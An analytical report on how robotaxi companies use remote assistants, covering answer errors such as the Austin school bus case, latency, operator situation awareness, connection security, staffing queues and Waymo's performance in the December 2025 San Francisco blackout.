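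The Austin question contained no recommendation, but it combined two questions: whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was another kind of bus, that the lights were off, or that the assistant could not see any lights.

Hurrying makes mistakes more likely. Wickelgren's review *Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff and Information Processing Dynamics* (1977) explains that people with ample time can usually speed up a little with almost no loss of accuracy, but their accuracy falls steeply once they have less time than the task needs. This is a risk for a company such as Waymo, which grades its staff partly on handling time. A few seconds may be enough to see whether a car is clean but too few to rewind the video of a bus that other traffic keeps hiding. A single time target for all requests would therefore put the most pressure on the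 requests that need the most time.

People are also swayed by what others do. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, volunteers judged the lengths of lines after hearing actors all give the same wrong answer. The volunteers repeated it about a third of the time, although people judging alone almost never made a mistake. *Collective Behavior in Road Crossing Pedestrians* (Faria, Krause and Krause, 2010) found that pedestrians were 1.5 to 2.5 times more likely to cross if someone near them had started to.

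Four cars had passed the school bus before the assistant answered. Most drivers stop for a bus with active signals, so this would have suggested to someone unsure about the lights that they were off. But the later drivers may have been following the earlier ones, which made the evidence weaker than it seemed.

### Making wrong answers rarer and less harmful

The simplest remedy is a cautious default, which usually adds only a short delay. For example, after the remote assistant answers "No", a car beside a school bus could stay where it is until its own sensors confirm that the lights are off and the stop arms are folded in, or until the bus leaves.

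The same default would be harmful at a dead traffic light, which may stay dark all day. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's lawyer Allison Drutchas told a federal safety forum that the company had learned to identify times when extra caution is no longer appropriate. The car should then "trust its opinion and proceed", even without an answer, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). Both policies make sense if the company sets a separate default for each kind of question, based on how long the obstacle will last and how bad a mistake would be.

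It would also help if the software asked about one visible thing, such as "Is the stop arm extended?", and offered the replies "yes", "no" and "I can't tell". Without the last option, an assistant with a blocked view has to guess. The software could also require the assistant to mark the stop arm on the image, which would make it harder to answer about the wrong part of the scene.

A second remote assistant could check answers that would release a car in a dangerous place. In the 1.5% example, another independent "No" would reduce the chance that the signals are active to about 0.015%, below the 0.05% limit. If the second assistant repeats 30% of the first assistant's errors, the chance is still about 0.5%, and the car should wait. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong recommendation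 from a computer. A second assistant would be more useful if the software hid the first answer and showed a different camera view.

In the same study, training that specifically covered this bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations people followed. All the companies train their remote assistants. Motional's course takes about 60 days. Waymo retrains its staff every six months and imposes "instant decertification" for mistakes. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations so that the person who made the mistake can practise the scene again. Aurora investigates why an error occurred and may change the software. That seems the most useful response when a confusing question caused the error, because decertifying the person who answered "No" in Austin would not change the question shown to the next person.

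Random audits are a poor way to find rare mistakes. If a team gives 10,000 answers a week and gets one in 2,000 wrong, it makes five errors a week. An auditor who reviews 100 of those answers at random has about a 5% chance of finding one. Auditors would do better to start with answers that later data contradict. In Austin, the car would have had a closer view of the stop arms as it passed them, and software could flag any mismatch between an answer and what the sensors detected afterwards.

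Koopman suggests measures that do not depend on the remote assistant's answer. Waymo could have used bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from school bus stops, or put safety drivers in the cars. He also asks what would make a company suspend operations when its vehicles repeatedly break a traffic rule, and whether people outside the company should have a say. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

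### When the ADS refuses good advice

A stricter onboard check would have kept the Austin car where it was, but strictness also causes errors. Smith calls this the "I'm sorry, Dave" question, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses an astronaut's order. Smith thinks the question deserves more attention in automated driving.

Good suggestions are far more common than dangerous ones, so even an accurate check will often be wrong when it refuses one. If 10 of every 1,000 suggestions are dangerous, a check that stops nine of them and refuses 2% of the 990 good ones will refuse about 29 suggestions, 20 of them wrongly. The check is still worth having if each wrong refusal causes a minute's delay and each correct one prevents a crash. A wrong refusal on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance could do much more harm.

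The car is also likely to refuse suggestions in the situations where people can help most. For example, it may stop because its software classifies a cloud of steam as a wall. The remote assistant recognises the steam and suggests driving on, but the onboard check uses the same faulty classification and rejects the path. Letting the assistant overrule the check would get the car moving, but it would also remove the protection against an assistant who mistakes a wall for steam.

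A company can reduce the problem without letting the assistant override the ADS. Waymo's staff cannot tell from the word "rejected" alone whether the software has detected a cyclist they missed, in which case they should not keep trying, or has misread a cloud of steam. The ADS could return a reason with each refusal, such as "object in path", and highlight the object. The assistant could then correct the classification, propose a path that avoids the disputed area, or have the car creep forward until its sensors get a better view.

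## What distance and delay prevent a remote assistant from doing

A remote assistant can give the right answer too late for the vehicle to use it. Some of the delay is latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the person. The person also needs time to understand the scene and reply, and the scene may change in the meantime. A delay matters little when the assistant is identifying an empty bag, but a gap in oncoming traffic may last only two seconds.

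### The latency figures

Senator Markey asked the seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published what they gave.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | – |
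| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Aurora gave no latency figure, saying that its trucks stay safe even if nobody responds. That is a fair reason for a company whose staff only advise. Tesla did not address the question in its letter. This omission matters more because Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, and latency harms remote driving most.

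The figures may not all measure the same thing. Waymo counts the time needed to transmit a piece of information, but video also takes time to capture, compress and display. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports about 413 ms between a steering input and its visible effect on the screen in a Munich simulator, before any network delay was added. Motional's figures are probably uneven because video travels one way and a short message travels back.

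Waymo told the senator that physical distance matters far less than network distance, and that its American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The senator's office answered that Waymo's own figure for overseas latency is two-thirds higher. Both are partly right. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes at least 68 ms to travel the 8,500 miles that Axios gives as the distance to the Philippines. That accounts for most of the extra 100 ms, and no improvement to the network can remove it. Travelling 1,000 miles takes at least 8 ms, which is too little to notice among the other delays.

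### How far a car travels while it waits

At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres a second. Waymo says only that the average time from request to answer, including latency, is "a matter of seconds". The last column of the table assumes 250 ms of latency each way and five seconds for the person to answer.

| Speed | Distance in 250 ms | Distance in 5.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0 | 0 |
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 5 m |
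| 30 mph | 3.4 m | 74 m |
| 65 mph | 7.3 m | 160 m |

If a cyclist swerves out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, the car reaches the cyclist in a little over two seconds. An ADS that starts braking hard within half a second can stop in about 20 metres. Without braking, the car would travel 74 metres before a remote assistant's warning arrived, and would by then be 44 metres past the cyclist. Moving the assistant from Manila to Michigan would shorten that distance by 2.7 metres, so the assistant's location makes almost no difference here. Advice cannot prevent this kind of collision, and neither Waymo nor Zoox relies on it to do so.

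For a car that has already stopped in a safe place, the same 5.5 seconds are only a short wait. But the car can still act on an outdated answer. Suppose the assistant sees a clear lane on video that is 250 ms old, takes a second to click on an approval, and the approval takes another 250 ms to reach the car. The answer is then based on a view that is 1.5 seconds old, and an oncoming car at 30 mph has come 20 metres closer. The ADS therefore has to check the lane itself before it pulls out.

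Crash alerts are the most urgent messages. Waymo aims to get them to its staff in about 100 ms so that a person can confirm the collision. But it also designs the ADS to pull over with or without that confirmation, so a fast alert does not give anyone a veto over the car's next movement. A veto is what the pedestrian under the Cruise robotaxi needed. (In Santa Monica the Waymo car stayed in its lane until an assistant directed it to the kerb, so the design evidently allows for exceptions.)

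### Where the 300-millisecond figure comes from

Senator Markey's office warns that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that nobody has identified what latency can make remote assistance dangerous.

The warning is based on a simulator experiment reported in *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), in which 28 people drove with delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms. They drove about as well at 150 ms as with no delay. At 300 ms they drove clearly worse in difficult tasks, such as steering round pylons, but often coped when the task was simple or slow.

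Delay makes remote steering harder because drivers steer by watching the result. If they see it late, they turn the wheel too far and then have to correct it. In a simulator study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, 25 people reversed their steering more often with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 7.6. The equipment already had a delay of over 400 ms before any was added, so all of them were driving well beyond the supposed danger point. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports delays of up to 750 ms in a vehicle's response to remote steering, but still concludes that the system was safe below 20 km/h.

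When a remote assistant answers a question, the ADS still steers and corrects the vehicle's path on board, without waiting for the network. An extra 300 ms of delay adds 6% to a five-second answer, which is probably less than the difference in response time between a practised assistant and a slow one.

Delay matters when a person sends repeated commands to a moving car. At the 10 mph that Tesla allows under direct control, a car travels 2.2 metres during a half-second round trip, about half its own length. Variation in the delay may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which people tolerated small, steady delays better than highly variable ones. Neumeier and colleagues, however, did not find that variable delay consistently made driving worse.

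A poor picture is probably worse for an assistant than a late one. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, a 4G connection offers a remote operator 3 to 8 megabits a second on average, so the software has to compress the video heavily. With 300 ms of added delay, their participants kept to nearly their best-case speed when the video used 2 megabits a second, but the researchers could not show the same at half a megabit. If compression blurs a school bus's stop arm into the side of the bus, reducing the delay won't help the assistant see it.

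### How long a newcomer needs to understand a scene

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is around them, what is happening and what may happen next. A driver builds it up during the trip, but a remote assistant starts with none because they first see the street when a request comes in, with the event already under way.

Researchers can measure situation awareness by showing people a clip of traffic, stopping it, and asking them to place the cars on a plan of the road. When 34 people did this with clips of 1 to 20 seconds, the accuracy of their layouts levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of relative speed were still improving with the longest clips. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), a review of such work, puts the time needed to judge relative speed at 20 seconds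 or more. According to Lu, Happee and de Winter, visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness.

Waymo's assistants usually finish a request within seconds, so many of them must answer before they could have formed a full picture of moving traffic. This limits what a company can sensibly ask them. An assistant can ignore most of the street when saying whether a truck is parked, and needs no awareness of traffic to check whether a car is clean. But an assistant who has been looking at a junction for four seconds is poorly placed to judge whether an approaching van will arrive before the robotaxi has crossed.

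People who are waiting for something to happen may also need time to refocus on the screen. In a trial led by Newcastle University, a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by 5.3 seconds on average, according to the university's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024). Even people whose only job was to watch several simulated cars took 13 seconds on average to respond when something looked wrong, according to IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* May Mobility keeps its assistants' phones out of reach during shifts, and Aurora restricts irrelevant conversation in the room.

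The cameras also lose information. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, note that remote drivers have only visual feedback and cannot feel the car move. A view from the driver's position also hides whatever is behind other vehicles and makes distances hard to judge.

*The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) compared that view with two others, one from above and behind the vehicle and one from directly overhead. The 37 participants, all licensed drivers, assisted a simulated vehicle at a busy city junction, with and without fog. The perspective affected how long they took to decide, but the best one depended on the situation. Boxes drawn round relevant road users, based on data from the vehicle's other sensors, helped to make up for the fog.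 In practice, such boxes can show only what the sensors and software have detected. They would help an assistant who cannot see a cyclist that the ADS has detected, but might falsely reassure the assistant if the ADS has missed the cyclist too.

In experiments for her doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people understood a scene less well when she added a rear-view picture. They made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree video in a headset instead of on a screen.

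Good equipment and suitable people can overcome much of this. In an earlier simulator study by Schrank's group, 34 people with the professional background that German law requires of a technical supervisor resolved typical requests quickly, even while doing a second task. Local experience probably helps too. Hans and colleagues found that remote drivers in Las Vegas covered distance more efficiently as they gained experience, mainly over their first 300 km, and that training for the specific area helped further. Waymo's assistants have less chance to get to know any one place because their next request may come from a different city.

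### When the connection fails

The companies describe similar plans for a lost connection. A Waymo car keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. A Motional car that loses its connection during a request moves to a safe position or stays in one. Nuro programs its vehicles to reach a safe state after a total loss of connection. If an operations centre fails, Waymo's system passes that centre's work to one of three others. Zoox also has more than one centre, so that a fire drill does not leave its robotaxis without help.

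Senator Markey's office takes these plans as a sign that the vehicles depend on timely information from people. The plans don't show this for ordinary driving. Motional says it stops its cars partly to keep track of its fleet, which a company might do even if its cars could drive well alone. The office makes a stronger point when it says the plans assume a vehicle can reach a safe place without guidance. A robotaxi stuck behind a delivery truck may have nowhere to pull over, and if its connection has failed, nobody in an operations centre will notice the fire engine behind it.

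A mobile network failure could cut off every car in a district from remote assistance at once. Earthquakes and large fires can bring down networks just when emergency crews need clear streets, and only people who could walk up to the cars could then move them.

### Attacks on the connection

An intruder might try to read the video, forge an answer, resend an old one or jam the signal. Encryption helps protect the video from being read. To prevent forgery, Waymo and May Mobility use mutual authentication, in which each end of the connection verifies the other's identity before accepting anything from it. May Mobility also blocks expired commands, which makes it harder to reuse an old answer. Zoox runs its traffic over a private wireless network that only authorised devices can join.

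Stealing an employee's access may be easier than breaking the encryption. Waymo and Tesla require staff to log in with a hardware device as well as other credentials. Waymo's certification rules also limit which tools a stolen account could use, and Motional limits each person's access to what their job requires.

These descriptions come from the companies' letters to Senator Markey, and the public can do little to check them. Waymo says the outside audit of its programme covered cybersecurity. Tesla says its security framework is certified to ISO 21434, an international standard for managing cyber risks in road vehicles. Nuro withheld details, partly because publishing them could create weaknesses, which is reasonable but means outsiders have to rely on the company's own account.

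Encryption cannot stop jamming. A car whose connection is jammed should pull over, so an attacker could strand vehicles but not steer them. An attacker who took over an assistant's account could do more. Waymo says its ADS can refuse any guidance it considers unsafe, but the Austin school bus case showed that a car may accept a false answer to a question of fact. An employee who gives such an answer does so by mistake and probably once, while an intruder could choose the moment and repeat it to many cars. Limiting how many answers one account can give, and requiring a second person to approve the most dangerous ones, would reduce that risk more than stronger encryption would.

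### What needs someone at the scene

A police officer directing traffic waves a driver forward, checks that the driver has understood, and may hold up a hand a second later to let a stretcher through. A remote assistant sees each gesture late and cannot nod back. The ADS therefore has to interpret most gestures by itself, and the officer cannot easily tell whether it has done so.

Distance also prevents an assistant from giving physical help. An assistant can suggest a path round a fallen branch but cannot drag it off the road. If a robotaxi has a broken wheel or a dead computer, the most the assistant can do is call a tow truck. Passengers sometimes need physical help too. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who was riding home from a party when firefighters opened the door to ask if he was all right. A person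 in an operations centre could have spoken to him through the car's speakers, but could not have shaken his shoulder or checked his pulse if he had failed to answer.

During the response to the Austin shooting of March 2026, a working Waymo blocked an ambulance. It had been picking up a passenger nearby and, according to Axios, got stuck trying to do two things at once. In a bystander's video, a police officer appears after about 30 seconds and has moved the car out of the way roughly a minute and a half later. A latency of 150 ms is about a thousandth of those two minutes.

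Remote guidance might have been quicker if the car had requested it and accepted a path out of its half-finished turn. But people were moving about in the road, and Waymo's staff cannot override an ADS that won't move. Tesla's direct control is meant for cars in awkward positions like this one, though it needs a good connection, works only if the ADS allows it, and gives an attacker more to exploit. Neither company's approach is clearly better, because Waymo's is safer against attacks and remote drivers' mistakes but leaves more of the work to the police.

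Austin's ambulance service told Axios that it trains its crews to deal with stopped driverless vehicles. Training makes the job faster, but dealing with a stopped vehicle during a mass shooting still takes an officer away from other work. In Dallas, a deputy constable also had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

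Regulators have begun to put more of the burden on the companies. Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In July 2026, NHTSA told robotaxi companies to keep their vehicles from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month (News Radio 570 WWNC, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, 2026).

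The officer in Austin and the deputy in Dallas could drive the Waymo cars only because those cars have steering wheels. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, so if it stopped across a road and did not act on a remote assistant's advice, a police officer could not get in and drive it away. The crew behind it would have to push it, tow it or find another street.

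## How many vehicles a team can support

If each robotaxi needs 30 seconds of help per hour of driving, one remote assistant could in principle serve 120 of them, so a company can run thousands of vehicles from a fairly small operations centre. The real limit is lower because requests come at irregular times, and a car may have to wait while the assistant helps another.

Sharing remote assistants among cars works only while requests are short, rare and independent. If each car sent one ten-minute request an hour, one person could serve at most six cars. If each car sent a 30-second request every five minutes, the limit would be ten. Independent requests arrive at a steady rate, since a delivery truck that blocks a car in Phoenix doesn't affect whether a car in Austin gets stuck. But a power cut can make hundreds of cars send requests at once, and the average workload is then a poor guide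 to how many people the company needs.

### Utilisation and waiting time

Utilisation is the share of their time that assistants spend on requests. Waiting time runs from the moment a vehicle sends a request until somebody opens it. Call centres relate the two with a formula called Erlang C, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. Let *N* be the number of people on duty and *A* the workload, meaning the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. As long as *A* is smaller than *N*, the chance that a request has to wait is

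*P* = *W* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *W*), where *W* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*).

The average wait is *P* times the length of a request, divided by *N* − *A*. The table applies this to cars that each need 30 seconds of help an hour.

| Assistants on duty | Cars driving | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 70% | 70% | 70 seconds |
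| 10 | 840 | 70% | 22% | 2 seconds |
| 70 | 5,880 | 70% | 0.3% | Almost none |
| 70 | 7,980 | 95% | 57% | 5 seconds |

Each assistant has 84 cars in the first three rows, but the wait almost disappears as the team grows, because in a large team somebody is nearly always free. A team of 70 can work at 95% utilisation and still answer within a few seconds on average. At that load, however, a 6% rise in requests would exceed the team's capacity, and the queue would keep growing until requests fell.

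The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which very short requests are the most common. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) makes the same assumptions about people who supervise automated cars joining a motorway, but describes the assumption about length as unrealistic because help is rarely instant. Its main point is that a central team replaces the separate queues for each slip road with a single queue.

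How a company measures waiting time also matters. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) separates the average wait each time a truck joins the queue from the truck's total waiting time. A robotaxi that waits 20 seconds at each of 15 junctions has a short average wait, but its passenger waits five minutes in total.

### Waymo's ratio of about 1 to 43

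On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 vehicles. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. The 70 also include the senior team, so not all of them are free to answer ordinary requests.

The 3,000 vehicles, on the other hand, are the whole fleet, including cars that are charging, being cleaned or parked. The fleet's four million miles a week average out to about 23,800 miles driven each hour. Assuming an average speed of 15 mph, around 1,600 cars were moving at a typical moment, or 23 for each assistant. More cars would have been moving at busy times.

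If a team of 70 supported the 4,000 vehicles that DiMauro reported for October 2026, the ratio would be 1 to 57, though Waymo has probably hired more people since February. Keeping the old ratio for the 20,000 vehicles planned by the end of 2027 would require about 465 people on duty.

The staffing figure also sets a loose upper limit on the request rate, which the companies would not disclose to Senator Markey. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer at most 8,400 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drove. The true rate must have been well below that in normal conditions, or cars would have been constantly waiting for answers.

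### Published estimates for larger fleets

Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every car drove itself. The estimate assumes that each car needs help once every 397 hours, for five minutes each time. The 397-hour interval comes from Waymo's disengagements in California in 2018.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, also start from the 2018 disengagement reports, in which Waymo had one disengagement per 11,154 miles. They study an unusual kind of help in which software simulates many versions of what a car might soon meet and sends each one to a different person, so a single request creates a batch of tasks. They assume that each task takes one minute and allow the number of tasks to exceed the number of staff only 0.1% of the time. With batches of 100, they estimate that all the traffic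 of the New York area at its busiest hour would need 2,710 people, who would be working 87% of the time. The Phoenix area would need 1,090 people, working 73% of the time.

Both estimates probably use a request rate that is far too low. At one request per 11,154 miles, Waymo's whole fleet would have sent about two requests an hour in February 2026. One person could have answered them all, but Waymo had 70 people on duty. Some of them were there as reserve or for other work, yet disengagements in test cars are evidently much rarer than requests from driverless cars.

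The studies are more useful for showing how staffing needs grow. In Daw and colleagues' results, Los Angeles has about 2.1 times the annual mileage of Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times the staff, because a larger flow of independent requests varies less relative to its size. Doubling the size of each batch of requests, however, exactly doubles the staff needed. The researchers warn that a company that treats batches as just a higher rate of single requests will always have too few people.

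Goodall gives a similar warning. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in the Boston area at an average moment. If all of them needed a remote driver at once, the entire national workforce of 19,072 could serve only one in eight. The actual share would be even lower, since most of those drivers would be off shift.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. When a Waymo car requests confirmation before crossing at a dark light, it waits at the junction until a remote assistant answers.

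Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January:

- **12 pm:** The first traffic lights had failed. For several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- **3 pm:** Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
- **5 pm:** Confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume, and answers took longer than normal. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited.
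- **5:55 pm:** Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back to the depot.
- **The next day:** Service resumed, except in limited areas that still had no power.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent at least some time in the affected area. Waymo attributes the congestion partly to slow answers to the cars' confirmation requests. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account, says the company introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It also says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The reason for the surge at 5 pm is less clear. At a later hearing, Waymo pointed to the growing number of dark junctions the cars were reaching. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun set just before five.

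### What the figure of 1,593 counts

The filing reports 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the vehicle drove on by itself, and the rest when somebody retrieved it.

Some accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but only 829 were in the area. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, correctly noted that some cars had stopped more than once. The average is 1.9 stops per car in the area, but the filing does not give the number of different cars that stopped, which could be anything up to 829.

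The figure could overstate or understate the effect of slow remote assistance. Waymo points out that it includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as a congested merge or another stationary vehicle, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of traffic. But it excludes waits of less than two minutes, so a car that blocked ten junctions for 90 seconds each would not be counted. The 96% share that drove on also does not show how long people behind those cars had to wait. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations in its answer.

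Waymo was slow to release the number of stalled vehicles. At a conference on 9 January, its representative declined to give it, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

### What the city reported

City officials described the evening at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, which fits the remaining 4% in Waymo's filing. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and getting in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

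Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One caller was on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the surge in remote assistance requests for both the hotline delays and the cars' separate wait for guidance. A fire crew could therefore be on hold while the car blocking its way was still waiting for guidance.

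Waymo and Carroll disagree about how much work fell to the city. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that first responders moved. Carroll said responders had to move many and had become "a default roadside assistance". Part of the difference may come from what each counted, since a firefighter can spend several minutes on a car that then drives away by itself. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a deputy fire chief who described a firefighter leaving other work to deal with a Waymo car encroaching on an emergency scene.

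### A model of the surge

A simple calculation shows how quickly a team can fall behind. It uses the 829 cars from the filing and the 70 assistants from February, and the other inputs are assumptions. Suppose all 829 cars are driving in the dark area at once, each sends a request after every two minutes of driving, and each answer takes 30 seconds.

1. Each assistant gives two answers a minute, so the team gives 140.
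2. While there is a queue, nobody on the team is idle, and 829 cars share those 140 answers. Each car gets one every 829 ÷ 140 = 5.9 minutes.
3. The car spends two of those minutes driving and half a minute being helped. It spends the other 3.4 minutes waiting for somebody to open its request.

At any moment about 280 cars are driving and 549 are standing still. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

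| Assumptions | Average wait | Cars driving |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.4 minutes | 280 |
| Each answer takes 45 seconds | 6.1 minutes | 187 |
| 140 assistants instead of 70 | 28 seconds | 560 |
| A request every 4 minutes of driving | 1.4 minutes | 560 |
| A request every 6 minutes of driving | A second or two | 765 |

If each car sends a request every six minutes, the fleet needs about 128 answers a minute, which is just under the team's capacity, and the queue almost disappears. Demand exceeds capacity when the interval is shorter than about 5.4 minutes. To remove the queue by hiring while keeping the two-minute interval, a company would need more than 166 people on duty, because an average of 166 would be busy at any time.

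The model predicts more long stops than occurred that evening. It would produce about 7,700 stops of nearly four minutes in the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended service, whereas Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in 11 hours. Many of the 829 cars were in the area only briefly, and they requested confirmation at some dark lights but not all. One assumption makes the model understate delays: it assigns all 70 assistants to San Francisco, although cars in other cities also needed help. The model explains how a queue can form suddenly after five quiet hours, but it can't be used to determine how long any car waited that night.

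### Why requests come together

Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help at any given moment. If the cars are independent, about 30 need help at once, and a team of 70 would practically never run out of people. Now suppose instead that all 3,000 cars need help together 1% of the time, and none need it otherwise. The average is still 30, but a team of 70 would be far too small whenever the cars needed help.

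Real fleets fall in between. Daw and colleagues give a formula for the spread when requests come in batches of *n*. If an average of 30 people are busy, the variance is 30 × (*n* + 1)/2. For single requests the standard deviation is about 5.5, and a company that wanted a margin of three standard deviations would put 46 people on duty. For batches of 20 the standard deviation is about 18, and the same margin takes 83. (They offer this approximation as a guide to intuition and warn that it may fail when requests are rare.)

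Robotaxis are especially prone to requesting help at the same time because every car runs the same software. When the traffic lights at a junction are out, some human drivers hesitate while others push through. But if one Waymo car requests confirmation under certain conditions, the next one to arrive probably will too. Larger fleets make the problem worse. Pooling lets a company serve five times as many independent requests with less than five times the staff, but if the extra cars drive in the same cities, a blackout also affects five times as many cars.

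Stationary robotaxis then add to the demand for assistance. A robotaxi that waits at a junction holds up other traffic, drivers swerve round it, and the scene becomes harder for the next robotaxi to interpret. Harder scenes produce more requests, and each request takes longer to answer. In the model, an extra 15 seconds per answer nearly doubles the wait. Smith saw robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the blackout. Answering a blocked car's request doesn't help until the car blocking it moves. Smith suspects that companies in general have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this can cause longer delays than the shortage of people.

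### Reserves, triage and fewer questions

At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said Waymo should be able to call on a much larger workforce in an emergency. Keeping people in reserve costs money even on ordinary days, and they would have to start work quickly, because in December service ended less than an hour after the surge began. Most of the questions in the surge were of one kind, so a company could train other employees to answer only those, which would take far less time than training a full remote assistant.

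Field staff can run short as well as remote staff. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) includes a "field operator", who goes to the vehicle when remote support fails. Sixty-three retrievals across a gridlocked city would strain most teams of field operators. The Voice of San Francisco reports that people at the hearing also discussed using delivery services such as DoorDash to help with stalled cars.

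Triage, or sorting requests by urgency, changes who waits but does not add capacity. *FleetAgent* proposes to automate it. Each car sends a description of the scene and its planned path in about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for raw images, and a language model scores the plan's urgency from 0 to 10. Small messages would help in a disaster that overloads the mobile network, but the scoring would need work. A plan that is "safe but inefficient" gets 5 and an immediate danger gets 10, so a car waiting at a dark junction might score 5 even with an ambulance behind it. The system also scores each car separately, although, as Smith points out, the right car to help first may be one that is blocking three others.

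A company can do more by removing the need for cars to ask. Once someone has established that the power is out across a district, hundreds of cars do not each need a person to confirm it, so one human decision can replace thousands of answers. The rule for when a vehicle should ask also favors fewer requests when the queue is long, because each car waits longer for an answer. However, a confirmation sometimes catches a mistake, and cars lose that protection on the night when the streets are most chaotic. Telling cars about the outage also does not help where police officers are directing traffic, as they had to that evening. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo's November 2026 recall covered this weakness.

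Waymo has adopted several of these measures. By the time of its January filing, it had an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Its director of product management told the March hearing that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dead lights at all. SFCTA says the company had also given its hotline staff more training and was creating a kind of triage. Waymo would not tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity or what its ratio of remote staff to cars in operation was.

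The regional marking is probably the most valuable change, because it prevents some requests from being made. The alert would have been less useful in December, since requests did not surge until about 5 pm. An alert based on the number of dark traffic lights the cars had passed could have warned the company hours earlier.

### Surges since the blackout

San Francisco lost power again on the morning of 18 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *Thousands of customers in San Francisco without power, PG&E says* (2026) reported that 120,938 people were affected shortly after 10 am and that traffic lights were out. KTVU's *PG&E outage cuts power for thousands in San Francisco* (2026) reported just over 9,000 customers later that morning. The gap may be partly due to timing, because PG&E was already restoring power by half past ten. Using this outage to test Waymo's changes would require the number of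 requests and stops that day. A good result would still be weaker evidence than it seems, because the outage was much shorter than December's and happened in daylight.

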